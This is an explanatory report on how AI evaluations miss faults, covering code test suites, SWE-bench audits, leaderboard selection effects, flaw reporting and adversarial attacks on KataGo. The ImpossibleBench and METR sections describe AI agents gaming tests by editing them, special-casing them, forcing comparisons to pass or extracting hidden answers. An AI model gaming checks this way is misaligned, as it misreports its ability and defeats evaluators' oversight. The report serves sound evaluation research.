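
A test suite runs the submitted program, so a confident opening cannot change its result the way it can change a language-model judge's. But the suite tests only a few of the program's possible inputs and uses those results to judge the whole program.

A few hundred random tests would almost always catch a fault that affects 5% of inputs. But people choose simple test inputs that resemble one another, and a fault can affect only inputs of a kind they didn't think of.

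### A wrong function that passes three tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises. The function should return the elements that two lists share, without repeats and in ascending order. ChatGPT's solution looks right, but its last line turns the sorted result into a Python set, which does not preserve order.

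| First list | Second list | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The program passes the first three tests, which come from HumanEval, but fails the fourth, which the researchers added. The standard version of Python keeps a small set in a table of eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by 8, so 8 goes in slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6.

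The program always returns numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order, so it would pass even a million tests that used only those numbers. The three HumanEval tests do contain an 8, but only in the first list, so the program never has to return it.

### Two kinds of error

A suite can accept a wrong solution, as here, or reject a right one. The second error occurs when the tests demand something the task never asked for, such as a particular function name. If a model really solves a share s of the tasks, and the suite rejects a share r of right solutions and accepts a share a of wrong ones, the model's score is

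s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

If r and a are both 10%, a model that solves 80% of the tasks scores 74% and one that solves 30% scores 34%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 40. In practice the errors cluster in particular tasks, so they can also change the order of two models with similar scores.

### Adding tests

Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to find more inputs like the fourth one. ChatGPT read each task's reference solution and proposed about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made about 1,000 more by varying these, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus ran the submitted program and the reference solution on every valid input and counted any difference in output as an error.

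The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. An open model, Phind-CodeLlama, had been slightly behind ChatGPT on the original tests and was six tasks ahead on the new ones. These models are long out of date, but the researchers also tried smaller selections of the new tests, and that comparison still matters to anyone who writes a suite:

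| Tests added to the original ones | Average tests per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the small bugs that researchers planted in the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All | 764.1 | 76.2% |

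Programmers often measure a test suite by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Coverage helped little here because a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault, as all three original tests above do with the line that loses the order. About four extra tests per task, chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes, did nearly as well as 750. Tests chosen this way may still miss mistakes that no earlier model made.

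Comparing programs with a reference solution works only if the reference is right. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One that checks dates rejected the 31st of every month because it lacked a pair of brackets. The original tests did not reveal the error.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, applied the same idea to SWE-bench. Each SWE-bench task gives a model a reported problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch, or change to the code, which must pass tests that the project's developers wrote to accompany their fix. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of these tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that engineers checked in 2024.

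In one task, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The project's test had missing values in both x and y. One submitted patch removed missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then differed in length. It passed the project's test but failed a new one in which only x had a missing value.

The new tests, written by GPT-4o, showed that 36 tasks had too few tests. Of these, 23 are in Lite and 26 are in Verified, with some in both. Among the patches that had passed the original tests for these tasks, 170 of 599 were wrong on Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 on Verified (15.7%). These rates cover only tasks known to have too few tests, so they don't describe SWE-bench as a whole.

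The researchers also repaired the parser, the program that reads results from the test logs, because it failed to recognise many tests. With both changes, they found 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes. As a result, 18 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 on the Verified leaderboard changed rank. The true number of wrong patches is probably higher, since the method finds a fault only if GPT-4o writes a test that reveals it.

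### OpenAI's two audits

UTBoost looked for wrong solutions that the tests accept, while OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is mainly about correct solutions that the tests reject. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

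In 49 of these, the tests require a detail that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions, so a solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 26, the tests check for behavior that the description doesn't mention. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three. The remaining seven have other flaws.

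The 59.4% figure can't be applied to all 500 problems, because the audited problems were chosen from those o3 failed. o3 will often fail a problem whose tests reject correct solutions, so flawed problems are overrepresented in that sample. The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

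The selection also makes the audit a poor guide to the opposite error, tests that are too lenient. If a problem's tests accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed it every time, so it would not have been among the 138.

OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved even though they should have been nearly impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter missing from the task description, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The projects are public, so models learn about the fixes in training, which helps them pass tests when the description alone doesn't give enough information.

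OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its 731 public tasks cover four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automated filter checked all 731 tasks, including the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then examined only those 286. In one, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The 445 unflagged tasks are counted as sound in both percentages, although neither review examined them, so both figures are more likely to be too low than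 too high, unless the reviewers were too strict.

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers called this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The filter probably missed more tasks of this kind, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that accepts incomplete work produces fewer failures.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. If the engineers' count of broken tasks is right, it passed at least 105. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed what the hidden tests required or already known the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that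 ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

An agent games a benchmark when it exploits a weakness in the scorer to pass a task without solving it in a way the task allows. For example, it might copy a fix from the commit history or change the tests. ChatGPT's list function, by contrast, was an ordinary mistake that the tests missed. The scorer records a pass in either case, so pass rates alone do not show how much gaming there is.

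*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured gaming with tests that cannot be passed honestly. It took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. If a correct function returns 4 for the input 2, the "one-off" version of the test expects 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the false one, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5.

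The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests and that the task description took priority over them. Any pass therefore broke the instructions, so the ideal score was zero. For SWE-bench, the researchers also removed tasks where the original fix passed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The SWE-bench tasks involve many files, and agents had more tools for them. The pass rate on the conflicting tasks is better evidence of gaming. An agent that sees a single odd test might conclude that the description is out of date, but the conflicting tests require a function to return two different answers for the same input, which is impossible under any reading of the task.

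Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the tests, gave a different answer on the second call, or made every comparison return true. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

The rates depended heavily on the agents' instructions and options. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one, which instructed it to stop and explain if a test was faulty. The same change reduced o3's rate less, from above 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the prompt was already strict, letting agents hand a faulty task to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

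Hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and kept scores on the ordinary tasks up, but the other gaming methods still worked.

These rates are for 2025 models on tasks with no honest solution. An agent that can solve a task has less reason to game it, so the 54% figure doesn't measure the share of GPT-5's ordinary passes that came from gaming.

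### Three estimates for one model

On tasks that do have honest solutions, an evaluator has to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this problem in June when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

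METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and reads off where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends on how METR treats the gamed runs:

| Treatment of gamed runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
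|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose, for example, that an agent tries the five longest tasks in a suite, solves one, games two and fails two. Its success rate on those tasks is 20% if the gamed runs count as failures, 33% if the tester leaves them out and 60% if they count as successes. At 60%, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks available, and the tester has to extend the curve to estimate it.

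METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting gamed runs as failures penalises the model even on tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting them as successes credits it for work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

The usual rule also works only if the gaming is caught. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. Any gamed run this process misses counts as a success. In ImpossibleBench, language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

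METR concluded from other evidence, benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

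### Why long tasks are hard to score

The wide intervals come partly from a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 take a human 8 hours or longer, and only 5 take 16 hours or more. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

METR runs each task six times, so the five longest tasks give 30 runs, but these provide much less information than 30 separate tasks would because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, for example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If an agent can game the scorer for one of the five long tasks, the group's success rate can move by 20 percentage points.

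Adding long tasks is slow and expensive. METR times most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them, and a single attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days. When it has no reliable human times for a task, it uses experts' estimates. It also can't make a long task by stringing short ones together. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work.

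Each long task must also have a result that a program can check, which much real work of that length does not have. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it grades their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. A long task that suits automatic scoring may therefore be easier for an agent than other work that takes a person as long.

### Choosing which score to publish

A leaderboard can overrate a model even if every verdict behind the score is honest. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

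In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the one they preferred. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Votes are a sample, so each version's score includes some luck, and the highest of several scores is on average too high. To show this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points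 above its true level.

Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may also be luck, but some probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the answers.

The paper's simulation of the advantage is less convincing. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical comment that appears to come from the site's organisers, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulation lets the versions differ. In the comment's own simulation, which used 50 identical versions, the scores differed negligibly.

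These results are compatible, because the scores of identical versions differ only by luck, and the effect of luck shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that selection bias disappears quickly because the published model keeps collecting new votes. If a model starts 22 points too high by luck and then receives as many new votes as it had before, the excess falls to about 11 points on average. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The site, now called Arena, lets all developers test several versions before release.

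A company that tests 27 versions of a model can find the one that Arena's visitors like most. New votes will remove the effect of luck on that version's score, but the score will stay high because voters do prefer it, even if it is no better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on conversations from the Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

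## How blind spots are reported and repaired

The person who finds a blind spot usually has to leave the repair to a developer, who needs enough detail to reproduce the failure, judge how serious it is and later check whether the repair worked. The fullest public example comes from Go, because the researchers who attacked KataGo told its developer what they had found and then attacked the repaired versions.

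### What a useful report contains

"KataGo loses to cyclic attacks" leaves out almost everything a developer needs. The table lists what a useful report contains, with the details that Wang and colleagues gave for their cyclic attack, which captures rings of stones that KataGo rates as safe:

| Item | Details for the cyclic attack | Use to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| System version | A named KataGo network, with and without the passing rule | Later versions may not have the flaw |
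| Budget | 4,096 visits per move for KataGo, 600 for the attacker | More search lowers the attacker's win rate |
| Access | The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights | Shows who could carry out the attack |
| Reproducible cases | Game records and code | The developer can replay the failure |
| Success rate | 97.3% of 1,000 games, with a 95% interval of about 96% to 98% | Rules out a lucky run |
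| Attacker's cost | 2,223 GPU-days of training | Shows how easily someone else could find the attack |
| Transfer | 6.1% of games won against Leela Zero, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo | Shows which other developers need to know |

Reports should give the computing power used by an attack as an absolute figure as well as a percentage. Wang and colleagues estimated that an attack on KataGo used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues later put the same attack at 10%. That figure was lower only because they had raised the estimate for KataGo's training from about 15,900 GPU-days to about 21,700.

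Wang and colleagues gave David Wu, KataGo's developer, game records to use in training, and published their code and many of the games. Wu confirmed both the passing attack and the cyclic attack himself. The researchers' public bot on KGS again beat other programs and lost to novices, and other players carried out the cyclic attack by hand. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

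### Reporting flaws in other AI systems

Reporting was simple in this case because the program was open-source and its developer was easy to find. Flaws in commercial AI systems are harder to report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. These systems include forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, databases of AI incidents, and bodies that coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that these channels existed.

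The forms differ widely in the details they collect. OpenAI's vulnerability form has 7 fields, while the one run by MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user accessed it and the user's location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box, so reports may lack even the first item in the table above.

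It can also be unclear which flaws a form covers. The Anthropic and Google forms in the survey accept vulnerabilities in the company's own systems, and OpenAI has separate forms for vulnerabilities and safety incidents. A judge's bias toward answers that open confidently may fit none of these categories, since no one has broken into a system or been harmed.

Eight of the 12 reporting systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several models therefore has to fill in several forms. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Recipients said they need to know whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, or is about to, so they can decide what to handle first, but only CERT and Google ask for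 this information.

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. It accepts reports of any flaw, under a broad definition that draws on their 2025 paper and includes flaws that have harmed no one. A few yes-or-no questions determine which further questions the reporter sees. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30. The tool produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can keep or send to several developers and databases at once.

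For flaws that involve child sexual abuse material, the tool directs people to the appropriate authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Reports of these flaws therefore cannot include the reproducible cases a developer would normally want.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the tool, and several organisations have agreed to receive reports through it. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing questions. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

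### Publishing cases and training on them

Publishing the failing cases lets other people verify them, warns developers whose systems share the flaw, and can improve the repair. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, KataGo's developers trained it on positions from the researchers' attacker and on other cyclic positions that online players had found.

People can also learn the attack from the same cases, as Kellin Pelrine, the expert on the research team, did from game records. In Go the damage is a lost game, but a published method for getting past a safety filter could do real harm before the developer repairs the filter. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their tool does not keep reports. The usual compromise in software security is to tell the affected developers privately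 and publish after they have had time to respond.

Cases used to train a judge can no longer reliably test it. A judge that has trained on 500 faulty answers and now rejects all 500 may have learned what is wrong with them or only what they look like. A tester can hold some cases back from training to test the judge, preferably ones that differ in form from the rest. Publishing cases can cause the same problem because later models may train on them, as happened with the fixes behind SWE-bench's tasks.

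Keeping a method that produces new cases is safer. Wang and colleagues could hand over their game records and still have a test, because they could train the attacker again.

### Adding budget or a rule

The simplest repair is to give the evaluator more computation, which requires no retraining. More computation helped KataGo only slowly, and the cyclic attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million visits per move. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust but isn't enough by itself.

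Extra computation helps more when the program uses it in the right place, as quiescence search does in chess. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), a set of KataGo release notes, describes two recent features of this kind. One of them, in place since April 2025, ensures that when a pass would end the game, KataGo properly searches both passing and playing on, provided it has enough visits. The passing attack exploited this decision, though the notes do not mention the attack.

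The other feature, added in October 2025, is an experimental cache for people who use KataGo to analyse games. If KataGo misses a strong move, the user can step forward through the variation until KataGo finds it. When the user steps back, the cached result makes KataGo much more likely to evaluate the earlier position correctly. This addresses the problem seen in Plaskett's Puzzle, where Leela found the mate once someone had played the first move for it. But the user has to step into the right variation, the network does not change, and the feature is off by default.

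A developer can instead add a rule that forbids the mistake. KataGo's rule against early passing stopped the passing attack but introduced a new weakness. Tseng and colleagues later found a similar problem with a setting called "conservativePass". One of their attackers begins by passing several times. When it does this as Black, KataGo could win immediately by passing in reply, because White gets extra points for moving second, but the setting prevents it from doing so. With the setting off, the attack no longer works for Black, though the researchers expect that training would then have found another one. A report should therefore list the system's settings along with its version.

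Rules of this kind suit a mistake that takes a single, easily recognised form. But there were several ways to game the score in ImpossibleBench, and making the test files read-only blocked only one of them.

### Three definitions of robustness

Before testing a repair, a tester has to decide what counts as success. No Go program plays perfectly, so some opponent can always beat it. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of success, each more realistic than requiring that the program never lose.

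A program is human-robust if it does not lose through mistakes that an ordinary player would have avoided. More precisely, imagine an all-knowing observer who watches the program's games and may hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person would consistently and intentionally achieve a substantially better result. Because the observer chooses the moments, the person doesn't need hindsight to know when the program is in danger. The result must be intentional to rule out lucky habits, such as some beginners' habit of wasting moves to capture stones that are already dead, which could block an attack they don't understand.

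Training-compute robustness at level p is the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against a program, while using no more computation per move than that program. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount, because nobody can try every way of training an attacker. For p = 0.5, the computation used to train the program itself is another upper limit, because an identical copy would win half the games.

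The third definition, inference-compute robustness, concerns how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this with each program's improvement against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. If extra search helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, the program is not robust in this sense.

A program can do well by one definition and badly by another. An attack that works only when the program searches little may still exploit a mistake no amateur would make and take little compute to train.

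### Training on known positions

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. KataGo then played both sides and learned from the result. As players found other forms of the attack, the developer added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

This worked well against the original attacker. By May 2023, the attacker, which had once won every game against KataGo without search, won only 119 of 2,050 (5.8%). It also lost all 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute of its original training, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The retrained attacker still captured rings, but by a slightly different method.

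Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with two later KataGo networks. The table shows how much further training the attacker had for each target and how often it then won:

| KataGo network | Further training of the attacker | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
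| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The 17.5% comes from only 40 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 33%. In their summary, Tseng and colleagues report that retraining raised the attack's win rate from 0% to 92%, but they do not give KataGo's search budget for the 92%.

The attackers were improving too, so the rising win rates do not show that KataGo's defences were getting worse. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained against that network. A newcomer would need more than 293 GPU-days to attack the latest network, because the last two attackers both started from the May 2023 attacker, which had taken 3,378 GPU-days in all. Counting all of their training, the attackers used 9% to 13% as much computing power as their targets.

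One attack on the December 2023 network, the "gift attack", did not involve rings. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The attacker uses the extra move to revive a dead group. KataGo fell for this even though it had trained under the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

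Pelrine reproduced the gift attack only against KataGo without search, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, attributes the failures to the difficulty of controlling KataGo's search by hand. KataGo has to examine that part of the board enough to choose the losing move, but not enough to find its consequences.

The researchers disclosed the new attacks, and in February 2024 the developer added positions from them to KataGo's training. The cyclic attack made for the December 2023 network won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. The gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers thought the flaw behind the gift attack might be recent, because the attack had failed against older networks. The developer examined those networks and found that they misjudged the same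 positions, so the attacker had probably just specialised in beating one network.

Early versions of KataGo also misplayed a difficult opening sequence, the Flying Dagger, until the developer added positions from it to the training by hand. When Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go program without those positions, it lost to a professional who played the Flying Dagger. The same method has worked less well for rings, probably because they can have many sizes, shapes and locations, while an opening sequence always starts in the same part of the board and has a limited number of important continuations.

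### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If an attacker can always find a form of the cyclic attack that training missed, an obvious response is to repeat the process until no new forms remain. Tseng and colleagues tried this with the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then retrained the attacker against the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play, which preserved its skill at normal Go.

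KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker in every round, usually winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Over nine rounds, this training took 282 GPU-days. Retraining the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Stopping a known attack therefore takes little compute, and most of the compute went to finding new attacks to train on.

After the ninth round, the final attacker still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its attacks differed from earlier ones in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who could beat one form could beat the others, because the defence is always to capture the inner stones before losing the ring. KataGo had played thousands of games against these attacks without learning this general defence.

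The repair also weakened KataGo's play. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 version beat the final repaired version in 66% of games, although both were far stronger than any human.

The ninth attacker had learned from every previous round, an advantage that a real attacker would not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers against only the final version:

| Attacker | Starting point | Computing power, relative to KataGo's | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
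|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final attacker from the nine rounds | The eighth attacker | 26% | not listed | 59% |
| New attacker A | An early version of the original attacker, before it learned the cyclic attack | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| New attacker B | The finished original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% |

Attacker A started from a version that did not use the cyclic attack, but rediscovered it. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring from pairs of stones with a gap between them, which are normally hard to separate. Near the end, the attacker threatens to split one pair, KataGo connects the stones, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

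The drop from 81% to 4% is good evidence of progress. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, describes the final version as easy to attack until it searches a lot. At 4,096 visits, the original attack had won 97% of games against the unrepaired program. By the third definition, the repaired program is fairly robust to attackers A and B, because it can overcome them with extra search. But the attacker from the nine rounds had also trained only against versions with at most 512 visits, and its attack still worked at 65,536 visits.

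That attacker also won 36% of games against KataGo's official December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. An attack developed against one repaired program can evidently succeed against another repaired separately.

### Changing the architecture

As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. If the weakness came from passing information between neighbouring points, this change might remove it. They trained a 16-layer transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and they estimated that it was slightly above that level with 65,536.

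A retrained cyclic attack won 78% of games against the transformer-based Go program at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits, and Pelrine, a human player, also beat the program. As the program got stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker.

The researchers tested whether the network had too few layers to follow a large ring by building a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where the distances are shorter. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they moved one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the complete ring correctly. Because the error also occurred on the small board, a few more layers would probably not have helped, although the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper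 network would.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by the same method as the transformer. It became vulnerable to the original attacker at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust. They cite another group that combined the two designs, which made the program harder to beat with cyclic positions but still vulnerable. KataGo's developers added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, though the playing engine could not yet run them.

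Training the attacker took 467% as much compute as training the transformer, mostly because the total includes the original attacker's training. Retraining alone took 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's 563. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much compute it would take to attack the program from scratch. It does show that the program is not human-robust, because an amateur would have saved the ring.

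### Testing a repair with an adaptive attack

In each of these cases, testing with the old attack made the repair look more effective than it was. Suppose 100 forms of an attack fool a program, and an attacker always uses one of the same ten. Training the program on those ten cuts the attacker's success to zero, even if the other 90 still work. To find out whether they do, a tester needs an adaptive attack, one designed or retrained after the repair.

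The attacker should have at least as much computing power and access as it had before the repair. Otherwise, its win rate may fall only because the attack was weaker. It also helps to train several attackers from different starting points and judge the repair by the most successful one. Testing the final version of KataGo with only attackers A and B would have given a win rate of about 5% at 4,096 visits, but another attacker could win 59% of games.

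A program may still be vulnerable after an attacker stops improving against it. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that worked even when KataGo used much more search. Attackers can also get stuck improving a poor method. Tseng and colleagues think this happened in three of their nine rounds, because the ninth attacker could beat all the versions that the attackers in those rounds had failed against.

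Tests that use less computing power can miss a weakness entirely. None of the attackers won with its characteristic attack on boards smaller than 11 × 11, and attacker A needed at least 15 × 15. Testing on small boards would have saved computing power, but it would also have made KataGo look safe.

The tester also has to check that the attacker's wins are genuine. While Tseng and colleagues were training the gift attacker, it learned to exploit a blind spot in their experiment's scorer. The program stopped games at 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, so the attacker prolonged games to that limit, when it could be ahead in a game it would have lost if play had continued. At one point, 59% of its games ended this way. When the researchers counted such games as losses, the share fell to 22%. They then made the penalty worse than the heaviest normal defeat, which ended the practice.

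A repair can be worthwhile even if it only increases the computing power an attack needs. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker needed more computing power for each gain in win rate when retrained against the repaired KataGo than it had against the original. They consider it plausible that much more repair training would make attacks on KataGo require too much computing power to carry out.

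In all these tests, the target stays the same while the attacker trains against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead keep learning during the attack. They also propose more efficient ways of generating varied attacks, and training against many different opponents instead of through self-play. They did not test any of these ideas.

### Repairs to language-model judges

There is less evidence about repairs to judges, and much of it comes from tests with known attacks. For example, the judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained rejected almost all of their empty replies, but these replies closely resembled its training examples. The original Go attack similarly resembled the positions KataGo had trained on.

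An adaptive test would repeat the process that exposed the flaw. A tester could train another model against the repaired judge and have people check the highest-scoring answers. If those answers include a new kind of empty reply, the repair covered only the kind already found.

In Li and colleagues' work on Alibaba Cloud's judge, standard attacks barely changed the judge's scores, but an attack tailored to it could move them by several points.

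Changes to the prompt need the same scrutiny, on several kinds of question, because removing the question from the prompt helped one judge far more on arithmetic than on general reasoning. Another kind of repair is to supply missing evidence, so that the judge can compare a reply with its sources and can catch an error however the reply is worded. The judge may still overlook the relevant passage, so a tester should also try long or confusing sources.
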